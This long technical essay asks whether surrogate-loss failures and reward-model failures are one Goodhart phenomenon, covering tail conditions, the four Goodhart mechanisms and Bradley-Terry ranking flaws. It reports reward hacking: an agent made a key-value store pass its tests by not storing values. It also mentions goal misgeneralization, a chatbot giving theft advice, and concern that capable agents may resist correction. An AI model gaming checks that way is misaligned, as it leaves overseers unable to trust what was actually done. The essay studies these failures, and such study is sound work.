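The categories overlap, because a correlation can stay positive while shrinking toward zero, and an average that approaches its minimum also stays below the maximum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" differently, for any case where M and G become negatively correlated among the top candidates.

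A benign case arises when G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If G has variance 4 and ξ has variance 1, then M has variance 5 and the expected value of G given M is 0.8M, so the average goal among survivors is about 0.8m when m is large. At m = 10, only about four candidates in a million survive, and their average goal is a little over 8, compared with 0 for all candidates. The correlation between M and G among survivors falls roughly as 4.5/m, because their values of M bunch more tightly just above the threshold as m rises, while their goals still vary around 0.8M with a standard deviation of about 0.9. At high thresholds, M is therefore almost useless for ranking the survivors, even though selecting by M greatly raised their average goal.

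Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this result to normal variables that depend on each other. If G and ξ have covariance c, the 0.8 becomes (4 + c)/(5 + 2c). A covariance of 1 lowers it to 0.71, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 1. Their result requires G to vary more than ξ. Without that condition, the coefficient can be negative, in which case selecting for M makes G worse. But M and G would then have been negatively correlated before selection, and few people would have adopted M as a measure.

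For a strong case, they let G follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and make large discrepancies far more likely when G is small. With shape b = 3 and scale η = 1, the chance that the discrepancy ξ exceeds x is exp(−G(x² − 1)) for x above 1. The chance of a discrepancy above 10 is therefore 37% for a candidate whose goal value G is 0.01, and about 1 in 10⁴³ for a candidate whose goal value is 1. Integrating over all candidates gives the following averages.

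| Threshold m | Share of candidates that survive | Average goal among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |

Mild selection nearly doubles the average goal value, and severe selection reduces it almost to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for large m the average behaves like (η/m)^(b−1), which is 1/m² here. At m = 10 that formula gives 0.01, but the true average is 0.14 because about 1% of the survivors still have very high goal values, which the formula leaves out. By m = 20 these survivors contribute almost nothing to the average, and the formula agrees with the integral. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed this dependence between proxy and goal to show what is possible, and nobody has shown that real proxies depend on their goals in this way.

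### Why the tails matter

When G and ξ are independent, the outcome depends mainly on how often ξ takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Wealth is heavy-tailed, unlike height. If M is the sum of two independent quantities and only one of them is heavy-tailed, an extremely high M almost always comes from the heavy-tailed one.

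How selective people can safely be depends heavily on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed, even when the correlation is the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a measure whose correlation with the goal is 0.99. If the discrepancy is normal, their approximation suggests that people can select as few as about the top 1 in 50 billion before the correlation weakens much. If it follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely in that case would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

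When the discrepancy follows a power law and the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average goal rises as selection increases, then falls sharply back to its starting value. Partway through, the score M and the goal G become negatively correlated among the candidates that pass the threshold. A candidate with a low goal value needs a larger discrepancy to pass, and under a power law, the larger the discrepancy needed, the further it tends to exceed that minimum. The highest-scoring candidates are therefore more often ones with low goal values.

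*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions of both outcomes. Suppose ξ is independent of G, and G has a finite mean.

- If ξ is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense and the tail of G is sufficiently lighter, then the average goal among survivors returns to the average for all candidates as m grows. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, meaning that all the optimization has gained nothing.
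- If the tail of ξ is light enough that the chance of exceeding t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of exceeding t, and G has no upper limit, then the average goal grows without limit.

They also apply the distinction to the KL penalty in RLHF. Suppose that under the starting model, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand and change almost nothing else. Its average reward would rise by more than 1, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.013 nats. Getting the same gain from rewards above a million requires a divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, the required divergence stays near 1 nat however high the threshold. So if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can have a very high reward and a tiny KL divergence with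 no improvement in what people wanted. The theorem does not imply that training will find such a policy, and the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed.

If ξ is independent of G, a candidate with a higher G always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold, so the average goal among candidates that pass can't fall below the average for all candidates. This is why the post *Constructing Goodhart* describes it as surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimizing a near-miss is worse than not optimizing at all. Sohl-Dickstein also notes in a footnote that selecting for error explains why the proxy comes to overstate the goal, but not why the goal itself gets worse.

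That requires some dependence between the goal and the discrepancy. The spam filter has such dependence, since lowering w improves the hinge loss on newsletters and causes the errors on spam. Dependence can do damage even with light tails. Suppose G is normal with variance 1 and ξ is normal with variance 4, except that ξ is zero whenever G is outside the range from −1 to 1. This measure is more accurate than one with the same error everywhere. Yet under strong selection nearly all the selected candidates have a goal of at most 1, because error no longer raises the scores of candidates with higher goals, and large positive errors are much more common than exceptionally high goals. With the less accurate measure, the average goal would have kept rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the worst case the average goal can fall without limit, even if the discrepancy averages zero and has the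 same variance at every value of G.

These results are the most rigorous support for the one-phenomenon view, but they prove less than the shared notation suggests. The difference between any two functions can be written as ξ, so the results depend on assumptions about how ξ behaves. Those assumptions might hold for a reward model and fail for a surrogate loss, or the reverse. Whether they hold also depends on the scale of the measure. Replacing M with exp(M) leaves every ranking, and so every selection, unchanged, but it can turn a light-tailed discrepancy into a heavy-tailed one.

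### The four mechanisms applied to a surrogate loss

The equation gives the size of the gap between a measure and a goal, but not its cause. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. If surrogate losses are ordinary proxies, these mechanisms should apply to them too.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for a good score favors lucky errors as well as real quality. If a developer compares a thousand spam filters on the same few hundred messages and keeps the one with the lowest loss, that filter will probably do worse on new mail, because part of its lead was chance. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. In a surrogate loss, the error due to chance comes from the sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

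In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. The spam filter with the added constant fails in the same way. Between w = 0.01 and w = −0.05, a lower hinge loss goes with fewer errors, and a developer who checked only that range would trust it. Past w = −0.1, the relationship reverses. With a calibrated surrogate and unrestricted models, however, the guarantee becomes tighter as the loss approaches its minimum, so the extreme is the one place where the developer can be sure of the relationship. Extremal failures of a surrogate loss therefore require a restricted class of models or a loss that isn't calibrated, such as the three-folder loss of Crammer and Singer.

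Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure changes how it relates to the goal. For example, if someone uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills, the windmills may slow the wind. A spam filter can't alter the messages or their labels while it trains on a fixed labelled set, but it can after release. If the developer counts mistakes by how often users move messages out of the spam folder, a filter that sends more mail there may get fewer corrections per mistake, because people seldom look in that folder.

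Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people began breeding the snakes. Spammers who reword their messages to get past a filter are adversaries too. They can't act until the filter is in use, unless they can tamper with its training data.

Regressional and extremal failures can happen while a developer minimizes a surrogate loss on fixed data, but causal and adversarial failures require the world to respond to the optimization. The consistency theorems exclude such a response by assuming the same data distribution for both losses. This partly supports the one-phenomenon view, because surrogate losses have no failure mode unique to them. However, some of the most notorious proxy failures cannot occur during training on fixed data.

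### Overfitting as one case among many

Some people who take Goodhart's law seriously object to equating it with overfitting. In the comments on *Tests make creating AI hard*, an online post about setting goals for AI researchers, one participant wrote that the two are the same thing. Another replied that Goodhart's law is broader. In this view, one of its mechanisms resembles overfitting, but its standard examples also include adversaries who try to break the proxy, and overfitting involves no adversary.

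The objection is correct, but the one-phenomenon view can survive it. The view requires only that surrogate failures be Goodhart failures, not that all Goodhart failures resemble overfitting. Adversaries are one of four Goodhart mechanisms. Someone in the same discussion made the narrower claim that the training objective is "just a proxy" and that researchers use a test set to notice when they have pushed it too far. Sohl-Dickstein also distinguishes overfitting, where performance on the proxy becomes better than performance on the goal, from the strong version of Goodhart's law, where performance on the goal gets worse in absolute terms.

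The drawback of this defence is that, as the family gets wider, we learn less about the other members from a remedy that works for one. Random noise during training can stop a model from memorizing chance patterns in its data, but it won't stop a spammer who studies the filter and tries again. The claim that surrogate losses and reward models are both imperfect measures is true but not very useful on its own. The one-phenomenon view becomes useful when it identifies properties of the discrepancy, such as its tail or its dependence on the goal, that predict failure in both cases.

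Checking those properties requires G, although the theorems allow for a goal that nobody has written down. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that G may be unknown, too slow to compute or impossible to describe in language people can follow, but they assume that every candidate has a true score. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise define the goal as a function from states of the world to numbers. This assumption holds for the spam filter, because its error rate is such a function. For the chatbot, it means that each answer has a definite degree of helpfulness, which people's judgments could estimate well or badly. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that in real settings people have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy, and they suggest combining several proxies for the same goal, which also presupposes that a single goal exists. If what people want from a chatbot is not a function, there is no G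 to subtract from M, so ξ is undefined and cannot be checked for a heavy tail.

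## The view that the gaps differ in kind

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to be helpful, and every answer has a definite degree of helpfulness, given by a function G that nobody can write down. On the two-kinds view, the theorems about surrogate losses still give no assurance about the chatbot. Confused or conflicting wishes would make the problem worse, but it arises even without them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that a system that optimizes a subtly wrong statement of one person's preferences can produce unacceptable results, even when those preferences are well-defined and fixed.

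*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gaps differ in kind, using software written by AI agents as its example. An evaluation gap exists when the tests accept a program that breaks its written requirements. A sound formal proof that the program meets the requirements closes this gap, and engineers have produced such proofs for real systems. A requirement gap exists when the written requirements differ from what the people responsible want. No proof about the program can close this gap, because what those people want has no authoritative written form. If someone writes down more of it, the list of requirements grows, but the longer list may still be wrong.

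In one of their cases, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent raised throughput about sixfold by not saving the values at all. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when they were requested. It passed every correctness test, and nobody had thought to write down the requirement that a database store the values its users give it.

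Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions. If people only want an 8-bit adder to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, the requirement can state the whole intention, and the gap is certifiably closed. There is a gap again if someone also cares about power consumption. An unwritten target is therefore a serious obstacle only when the intention is too large to state in full, as it is for a helpful chatbot.

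### What a proof loses

Bartlett and colleagues' theorem bounds a spam filter's excess error in terms of its excess surrogate risk. Replacing the error rate with an unwritten target G affects every part of that result.

An error rate can't be below zero, so a filter that misfiles 3% of mail is at most three percentage points from the best attainable rate, even if its developer doesn't know that rate. Nobody knows how helpful the best attainable answer is, or in what units to measure the shortfall. Even a complete ranking of the answers would not supply a unit, since G and exp(G) give the same ranking. Without a unit, a shortfall of 0.02 could be trivial or enormous.

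The proof also compares, for each message, the error that a mistake adds with the surrogate loss it adds. For the chatbot, the equivalent calculation would give the helpfulness lost when an answer to a given prompt scores one point below the maximum reward. Nobody can do this calculation because helpfulness, unlike the reward, has no formula.

The labelers' comparisons alone cannot bound how far a chatbot falls short of what was intended. Suppose two possible intentions, G₁ and G₂, agree on every answer the labelers compared but disagree about other answers. A reward model that reproduces all the comparisons fits both equally well. After reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers unlike those the labelers saw, and these could be nearly the best possible under G₁ and terrible under G₂. A message classifier's error rate is not ambiguous in this way, because its formula determines what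 counts as a mistake once a message has a label.

A held-out test doesn't settle the matter either. If the chatbot's developer sets aside some of the comparisons for testing, the result only measures agreement with the labelers on the kinds of answers they saw.

The developer also can no longer compute when to stop. In the earlier example of a filter with an added constant, anyone counting errors would have stopped training before the filter got worse. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives a stopping rule for best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward score. If average answer quality rises with score rank up to some rank and then falls, the quality of the selected answer also rises and then falls as N grows, so it is best to stop at the first N where drawing one more answer doesn't help. The rule requires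 knowing which answers were correct, so the paper applies it to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A developer who sees only the reward can't use the rule, because the reward keeps rising even after the answers start getting worse.

### What people can still do

People can often recognize a bad answer, choose the better of two, or reject a proposed rule without having a better one. Most people, if told that a chatbot will earn reward whenever a user thanks it, would quickly realize that it might flatter users. Krentsel and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge a particular behaviour than to state the general rule behind their judgment.

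If competent judges find nothing wrong with 1,000 randomly chosen answers from a chatbot, its rate of recognizably bad answers is probably below 0.3%. This figure applies only to that chatbot on similar prompts, and only to faults the judges can see. It also doesn't show how much better the answers could have been. If the chatbot is trained further, the judges have to check a new sample.

Developers can also act cautiously on several interpretations of an intention at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that an imperfect safety specification is a problem for any approach that formally certifies a system against it. The paper proposes blocking an action if the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold under any plausible interpretation of the specification. Developers don't need to know which interpretation is right, but the right one must be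 among those considered.

### Which target, and which gap?

So far G has stood for "what the developer wants", which can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets and finds a difficulty with each.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | It may take my words too literally |
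| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | I may be misinformed, or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | I may choose things that hurt me |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | I could still want to harm myself or others |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | What is best for me may wrong someone else |
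| Values | What it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines it | People disagree about the values and about who should choose them |

If a user asks for ways to stay awake for a third night to finish a report, a chatbot that follows instructions would list stimulants. One that follows intentions might offer to shorten the report, and one that serves interests might urge the user to sleep. An answer can be nearly the best by one of these standards and far from the best by another, so any claim about the size of the gap has to specify the target. Labelers' comparisons don't determine which target to use. Gabriel argues that data about what people do or believe can't by itself establish what a system ought to do, because the people could be mistaken.

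Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini introduced a different set of distinctions in 2018, based on where a failure enters. The ideal specification is what the designers have in mind, the design specification is what they use to build the system, and the revealed specification is the objective that best describes what the system does. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls the gap between the ideal and design specifications "misspecification". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies the gap between the design specification and the system's behaviour. It describes an agent in a simulated world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and was repeatedly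 penalised, even though the reward was correct throughout.

The logistic loss and the error rate are both written down, so both belong to the design specification. The surrogate theorems link one part of the design to another, but they don't establish whether the design matches the ideal.

When the ideal is unwritten, it can be hard to tell which gap caused a failure, whereas a developer could investigate a misfiled email by looking up its label. InstructGPT once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to be informative but not harmless, although its developers wanted both. That would be a failure to learn the right goal from correct feedback. But Ouyang and colleagues had told their labelers to put helpfulness first during training, so the labelers might have preferred that answer, in which case the feedback was wrong.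 One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labelers had been split, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

### From an unknown gap to a limit on training

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, build the difference between written and intended targets into an argument for limiting how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. They start with the written objective. Let L(f) be the expected loss of model f on all the cases it will meet. The trained model is f̂, the model with the lowest loss on the training data is f̃, the best model in the available class is f_H, and the best function of any kind is f*. Then

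L(f̂) − L(f*) = [L(f̂) − L(f̃)] + [L(f̃) − L(f_H)] + [L(f_H) − L(f*)].

The terms in brackets are the optimization error, from an imperfect search; the estimation error, from limited data; and the approximation error, from a limited class of models. The optimization error can be negative, because a model whose training stopped early can do better on new data than the model that fits the training data best, although Maier and colleagues say that none of the three can be. The total still can't be negative, and in practice it is almost never zero, so training does not produce a model that fully meets even its written objective.

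Their next premise is that a bound on this total doesn't bound the shortfall on the developer's goal G, because all the terms measure L, and a model can be nearly optimal for L while falling short on G by any amount. They support this by arguing that the proxy and the goal inevitably differ. But the logistic loss also differs from the error rate, and a bound on the first still gives a bound on the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues about safety that a mismatch between the specified objective and the human one doesn't prove that there is a consequential defect, since the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. The premise holds for the chatbot because nobody has derived a relationship between its reward and its helpfulness.

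Maier and colleagues then turn to the discrepancy ξ = M − G, where M is the proxy as a score to maximize. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, and also Majka and El-Mhamdi, showed that the result of strong selection can depend on the tails of ξ and G. Maier and colleagues reason that since nobody can write G as a formula, nobody can examine those tails, so nobody can tell in advance when more optimization will start to reduce G. This is plausible only as a claim about prediction, since people might notice afterwards that the answers have become worse.

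Finally, they argue that a general-purpose system's proxy leaves out so much of its goal that the discrepancy between the two is unlikely to have the thinner tail. They conclude that the strong Goodhart regime, where further optimization makes things worse, is "a plausible default". They also expect highly capable agents to resist correction, which could make the damage irreversible. They therefore recommend that developers limit optimization, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

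### Is the worst regime the default?

The weakest step in the argument is the move from unknown tails to the worst regime. Ignorance of a distribution doesn't justify expecting its worst form, so the argument rests on the claim that the many things a proxy leaves out give ξ a thick tail. Even if they do, G doesn't necessarily get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a result for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an exponentially distributed discrepancy. Only the discrepancy is unbounded above, so ξ has the thicker tail. If ξ has a mean of 0.1, the average goal rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 as selection increases, then stays there under stronger selection. Even a power-law discrepancy, if it is independent of G, can at most cancel the gains from selection.

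The discrepancy does real harm only when it and the goal are dependent, and a thinner tail can then be worse. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong regime, raising the tail parameter b from 3 to 5 thins the tail, but the average goal then shrinks like 1/m⁴ instead of 1/m² as the threshold m rises. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can do damage if they vary most among bad answers, because the highest scores then come mainly from bad answers. In one simulation where the proxy failed, its ranking accuracy was still 83%. Tail thickness alone therefore can't establish or rule out the worst regime.

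The thickness of a tail also depends on the scale. Maier and colleagues suggest turning a loss L into a score M = exp(−L), which never exceeds 1 if the loss is never negative. A very large ξ then requires a very negative G, and how negative G gets depends on a unit that nobody has chosen.

The available measurements don't suggest that the worst regime is common. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that the open reward model Starling would score unusually highly. If 1% of a policy's outputs were the highest-scoring text they found, the policy would be about 13 nats from its starting model, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. Light tails in the reward suggest light tails in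 its error but don't prove them.

Gui and colleagues measured the outcome directly for 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt. They found that failures among the top-scoring answers were rare and confined to code generation. In a separate experiment with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, they found no clear decline in accuracy when the reward models saw both the question and the answer. When one model saw only the answer, accuracy peaked with 4 answers and was six percentage points lower with 256.

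This evidence is limited in ways that favor the two-kinds view. A finite sample can't show what happens under stronger selection. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, the results kept improving up to N = 512, although their theorem shows that the gains must eventually vanish. The researchers could also detect failures only because the tasks had checkable answers, so the best evidence that proxies usually work comes from written targets. Maier and colleagues are also concerned with how the discrepancy varies across the models that training might produce, but these experiments measure how scores vary across answers.

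A limit on optimization might still be sensible as a precaution. If the damage would be irreversible, a small chance of the worst regime could justify stopping early, even if that regime isn't the default. Whether it does depends on how bad the damage would be, how likely it is, and what people lose by stopping. This argument doesn't determine where to stop, because a safety margin has to be measured from the point where optimization starts to do harm, and the argument's premise is that nobody can locate that point.

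### A hidden function is still a function

The main reply to the two-kinds view is that a theorem can apply to a function whose values nobody knows. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem refers to the probability that each message is spam, which no developer knows, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems hold for a goal that nobody can compute. The variety of targets doesn't rule out a mathematical treatment either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that reward functions can encode any desired behaviour, including behaviour that serves any of Gabriel's six targets, if the reward may depend on more than the current situation. It adds that reward functions may not be the best way to represent norms.

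Suppose a reward score M is always within 0.1 of an answer's actual helpfulness, G. Then the highest-scoring answer is at most 0.2 less helpful than the most helpful answer. The highest-scoring answer's helpfulness is at least its score minus 0.1, its score is at least that of the most helpful answer, and the most helpful answer's score is at least its helpfulness minus 0.1. The proof holds even if nobody can compute G, so the claim that no theorem can relate a proxy to an intention is false.

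The two cases differ in where the premise comes from. For the hinge loss, the relationship between the surrogate and the error rate follows from their formulas, and anyone can check the calculation. For the reward model, "never more than 0.1 away" is an assumption about every answer the chatbot might give, including kinds no one has read. If the assumption fails for a few extreme answers, selecting for high scores is likely to pick them out. Defenders of the two-kinds view can accept the theorem and say that the whole problem is now to justify its premise. Answering them requires a premise that evidence could support. Assumptions about how people's judgments arise from G are the natural candidates, because developers can collect judgments even when they can't observe G.

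## Extending the theory from preference labels to rankings

People who think the theory can be extended start with fitting the reward model, which already has a written target, the share of labeled pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Minimizing the logistic loss leads to the best ranking if the labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but can lead to a worse one if they don't.

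### The loss and the count

For each comparison, let w be +1 if the labeler prefers answer y to answer y′, and −1 if the labeler prefers y′. A reward model h scores both answers, and Δh = h(x, y) − h(x, y′) is the difference between the scores. The 0-1 pairwise ranking loss is 1 if Δh has the wrong sign and 0 otherwise. Its average is the ranking error, the share of comparisons that the model ranks differently from the labeler. The Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + exp(−w·Δh)), is the surrogate.

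Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same surrogate without a separate reward model. It relies on a fact about the RLHF objective with the KL penalty: the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. DPO therefore takes β·log(π/π_ref) as the score and trains the chatbot directly on the labels. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, the difference in scores rises from 0 to 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, compared 33 training objectives algebraically and found that ten of them, including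 DPO, are one objective in different notation. Results about this surrogate therefore cover many methods.

### When one scale explains every label

Suppose the labelers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some score r*. An answer that scores d higher than another wins with probability σ(d), which is above one half exactly when d is positive. Ordering the answers by r* therefore agrees with the majority on every pair, and no other ranking has a lower error. Minimizing the logistic loss recovers r* up to a constant for each prompt, given enough data and a class of reward models that includes r*. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites six papers that prove versions of this result.

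Some ranking problems satisfy the model automatically. Suppose each answer is either good or bad, answer i is good with probability η_i independently of the others, and every comparison is between a good answer and a bad one. When i is compared with j, the chance that i is the good one is σ(s_i − s_j), where s_i = log(η_i/(1 − η_i)). This setting is called bipartite ranking. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) notes that researchers have proved excess-risk bounds for the logistic and exponential losses in it. The hinge loss, which gave the best bound for the spam filter, is inconsistent here.

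In general, though, the model requires odds to multiply, which is a strong assumption about the labels. If labelers prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by three to one, they must prefer A to C by six to one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how far preferences depart from the model with a quantity called triangle-curl, and separates this departure from the error due to a limited class of scores.

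### A ranking that the logistic fit gets wrong

Suppose that 60% of labelers rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A, and that the developer samples all three pairs equally often. Most labelers prefer A to B and A to C, and all prefer B to C, so A > B > C agrees with the majority on every pair. Its ranking error is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 4/15, the lowest possible.

The logistic fit puts B first. Its scores place B 0.31 above A, and A 1.24 above C.

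| Pair | Labelers who prefer the first | What the logistic fit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The order B > A > C has a ranking error of (0.6 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 1/3. Neither more labels nor a larger model would reduce this error, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any answer any score.

The fit orders answers by their total wins. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero, so each answer's predicted wins, summed over its rivals, equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. Here B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C, for a total of 1.4, while A has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and C has 0.4.

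The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their wins over all rivals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a fitted reward model ranks answers by this rule whenever its input omits something that affects the labels, such as the labeler's group. They call the missing information hidden context. Their theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the model can give any answer any score.

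A reward model inherits the well-known oddities of the Borda count. The order of two answers depends on which others the labelers saw. If the developer never samples C, A comes first, beating B by 60% to 40%. Labelers can also gain by misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who want A claim to rank the answers A > C > B, the totals become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A wins.

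### Why ranking is harder than filtering mail

A spam filter that can compute any function can score each message separately, but a reward model can't choose the score difference for each pair separately, because the difference between B and C has to equal the difference between B and A plus the difference between A and C. In the example, the lowest average logistic loss for any set of scores is 0.560. Choosing the best difference separately for each pair would lower it to 0.449. The minimizability gap is therefore 0.111, even though the class contains every possible scoring function.

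*On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) shows why it is hard to find a consistent convex surrogate for ranking search results. If majorities can form cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, every ranking has to contradict at least one majority, and finding the ranking with the lowest weighted error is NP-hard. Computers can minimize most convex losses efficiently, so a convex surrogate that was consistent for every set of preferences would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which most researchers believe is impossible.

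They also studied a "low-noise" case, in which the net preference for A over C is at least the net preference for A over B plus the net preference for B over C. Although the best ranking is obvious in this case, they proved that minimizing a convex loss that adds up a penalty for each pair can still produce the wrong ranking. The same is true of versions that require larger score differences for stronger preferences. The three-answer example is not low-noise, since the net preference for A over C is 0.2 and the other two net preferences add up to 1.2.

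When all pairs are equally common, sorting by total wins gives the right order in every low-noise case, so the logistic fit can fail there only if some pairs are more common than others. One of Duchi and colleagues' constructions has these frequencies:

- 25% of comparisons are between A and B, and A always wins.
- 1% are between B and C, and B always wins.
- 74% are between A and C, and A wins about two thirds of them.

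With these labels, the logistic fit puts C about 2.5 points above B, although every labeler who compared the two chose B. B's many losses to A push its score 3.3 points below A's, while C's mixed record keeps it within 0.8 points of A. When the pairs are as common as in the training data, this mistake raises the ranking error only from 24% to 25%. If the three pairs later become equally common, it raises the error from 11% to 44%.

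*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, a later paper by Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012), offers a remedy by combining many people's judgments of the same query before fitting a model, and proves that suitable losses are then consistent. In the three-answer example, replacing the labels on each pair with the majority's choice would put A first. The method suits a search engine, which receives the same query many times. Chatbot users mostly write different prompts, so few prompts get enough judgments to combine.

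### From winning comparisons to average benefit

A developer may care more about which answer does users the most good on average than about which wins the most comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students, so answers that mention the grants lose most comparisons with answers that don't.

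Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 units of benefit from the information and 20% gain 1 unit. The average benefit is 0.12, so the chatbot should include the information. If the 20% gain only 0.3 units, the average is −0.02 and the chatbot should leave it out. Both cases produce the same labels, 80% against and 20% in favor. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can correctly rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The logistic fit recovers the correct ranking if the differences between people act like random noise that is independent and has the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

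They also found the effect of mixed labels in real data. In a public dataset of comparisons, labelers judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the data given to the reward model didn't record which standard applied. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer. Compared with the ordinary model trained on both sets of labels, ranking answers by a pessimistic score from that range reduced the figure from 25% to 13% and lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness by two percentage points.

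A stronger assumption about how people choose gives a positive result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses y over y′ with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))). Here β measures how reliably people choose what benefits them and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Users with a slight preference choose the other answer more often than users with a strong one, so the labels carry some information about how much users care.

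Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best attainable average utility to the average utility of the answer the method selects. Let D = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a ratio below D, even with unlimited users. The answer with the highest logistic score has a ratio of at most D². For β = 5, D is about 2.5 and D² is about 6.4, so this answer provides at least about 16% of the best average utility.

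This is the kind of theorem we should expect if the extendable view is right. It bounds the shortfall on an unobserved quantity, using an assumption about how people's judgments arise from that quantity. The guarantee is weak, and it holds only if the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently. If the choice of one depends on the other, the ratio can be unbounded for any given β. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes between pairs of chatbots, because the leaderboard deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

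### Reward models that cannot separate every pair

Restricting the class of reward models causes a different problem, which arises even when all labelers agree. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether any H-consistency bound can hold for the ranking error. They make three assumptions about the class H:

- For any pair of answers and either label, some model in H ranks the pair correctly.
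- However small a number ε we choose, there is some prompt and pair of answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in H. Mohri and Zhong call this equicontinuity, although their condition is weaker than the usual one.
- H contains the zero function, which gives every answer a score of 0.

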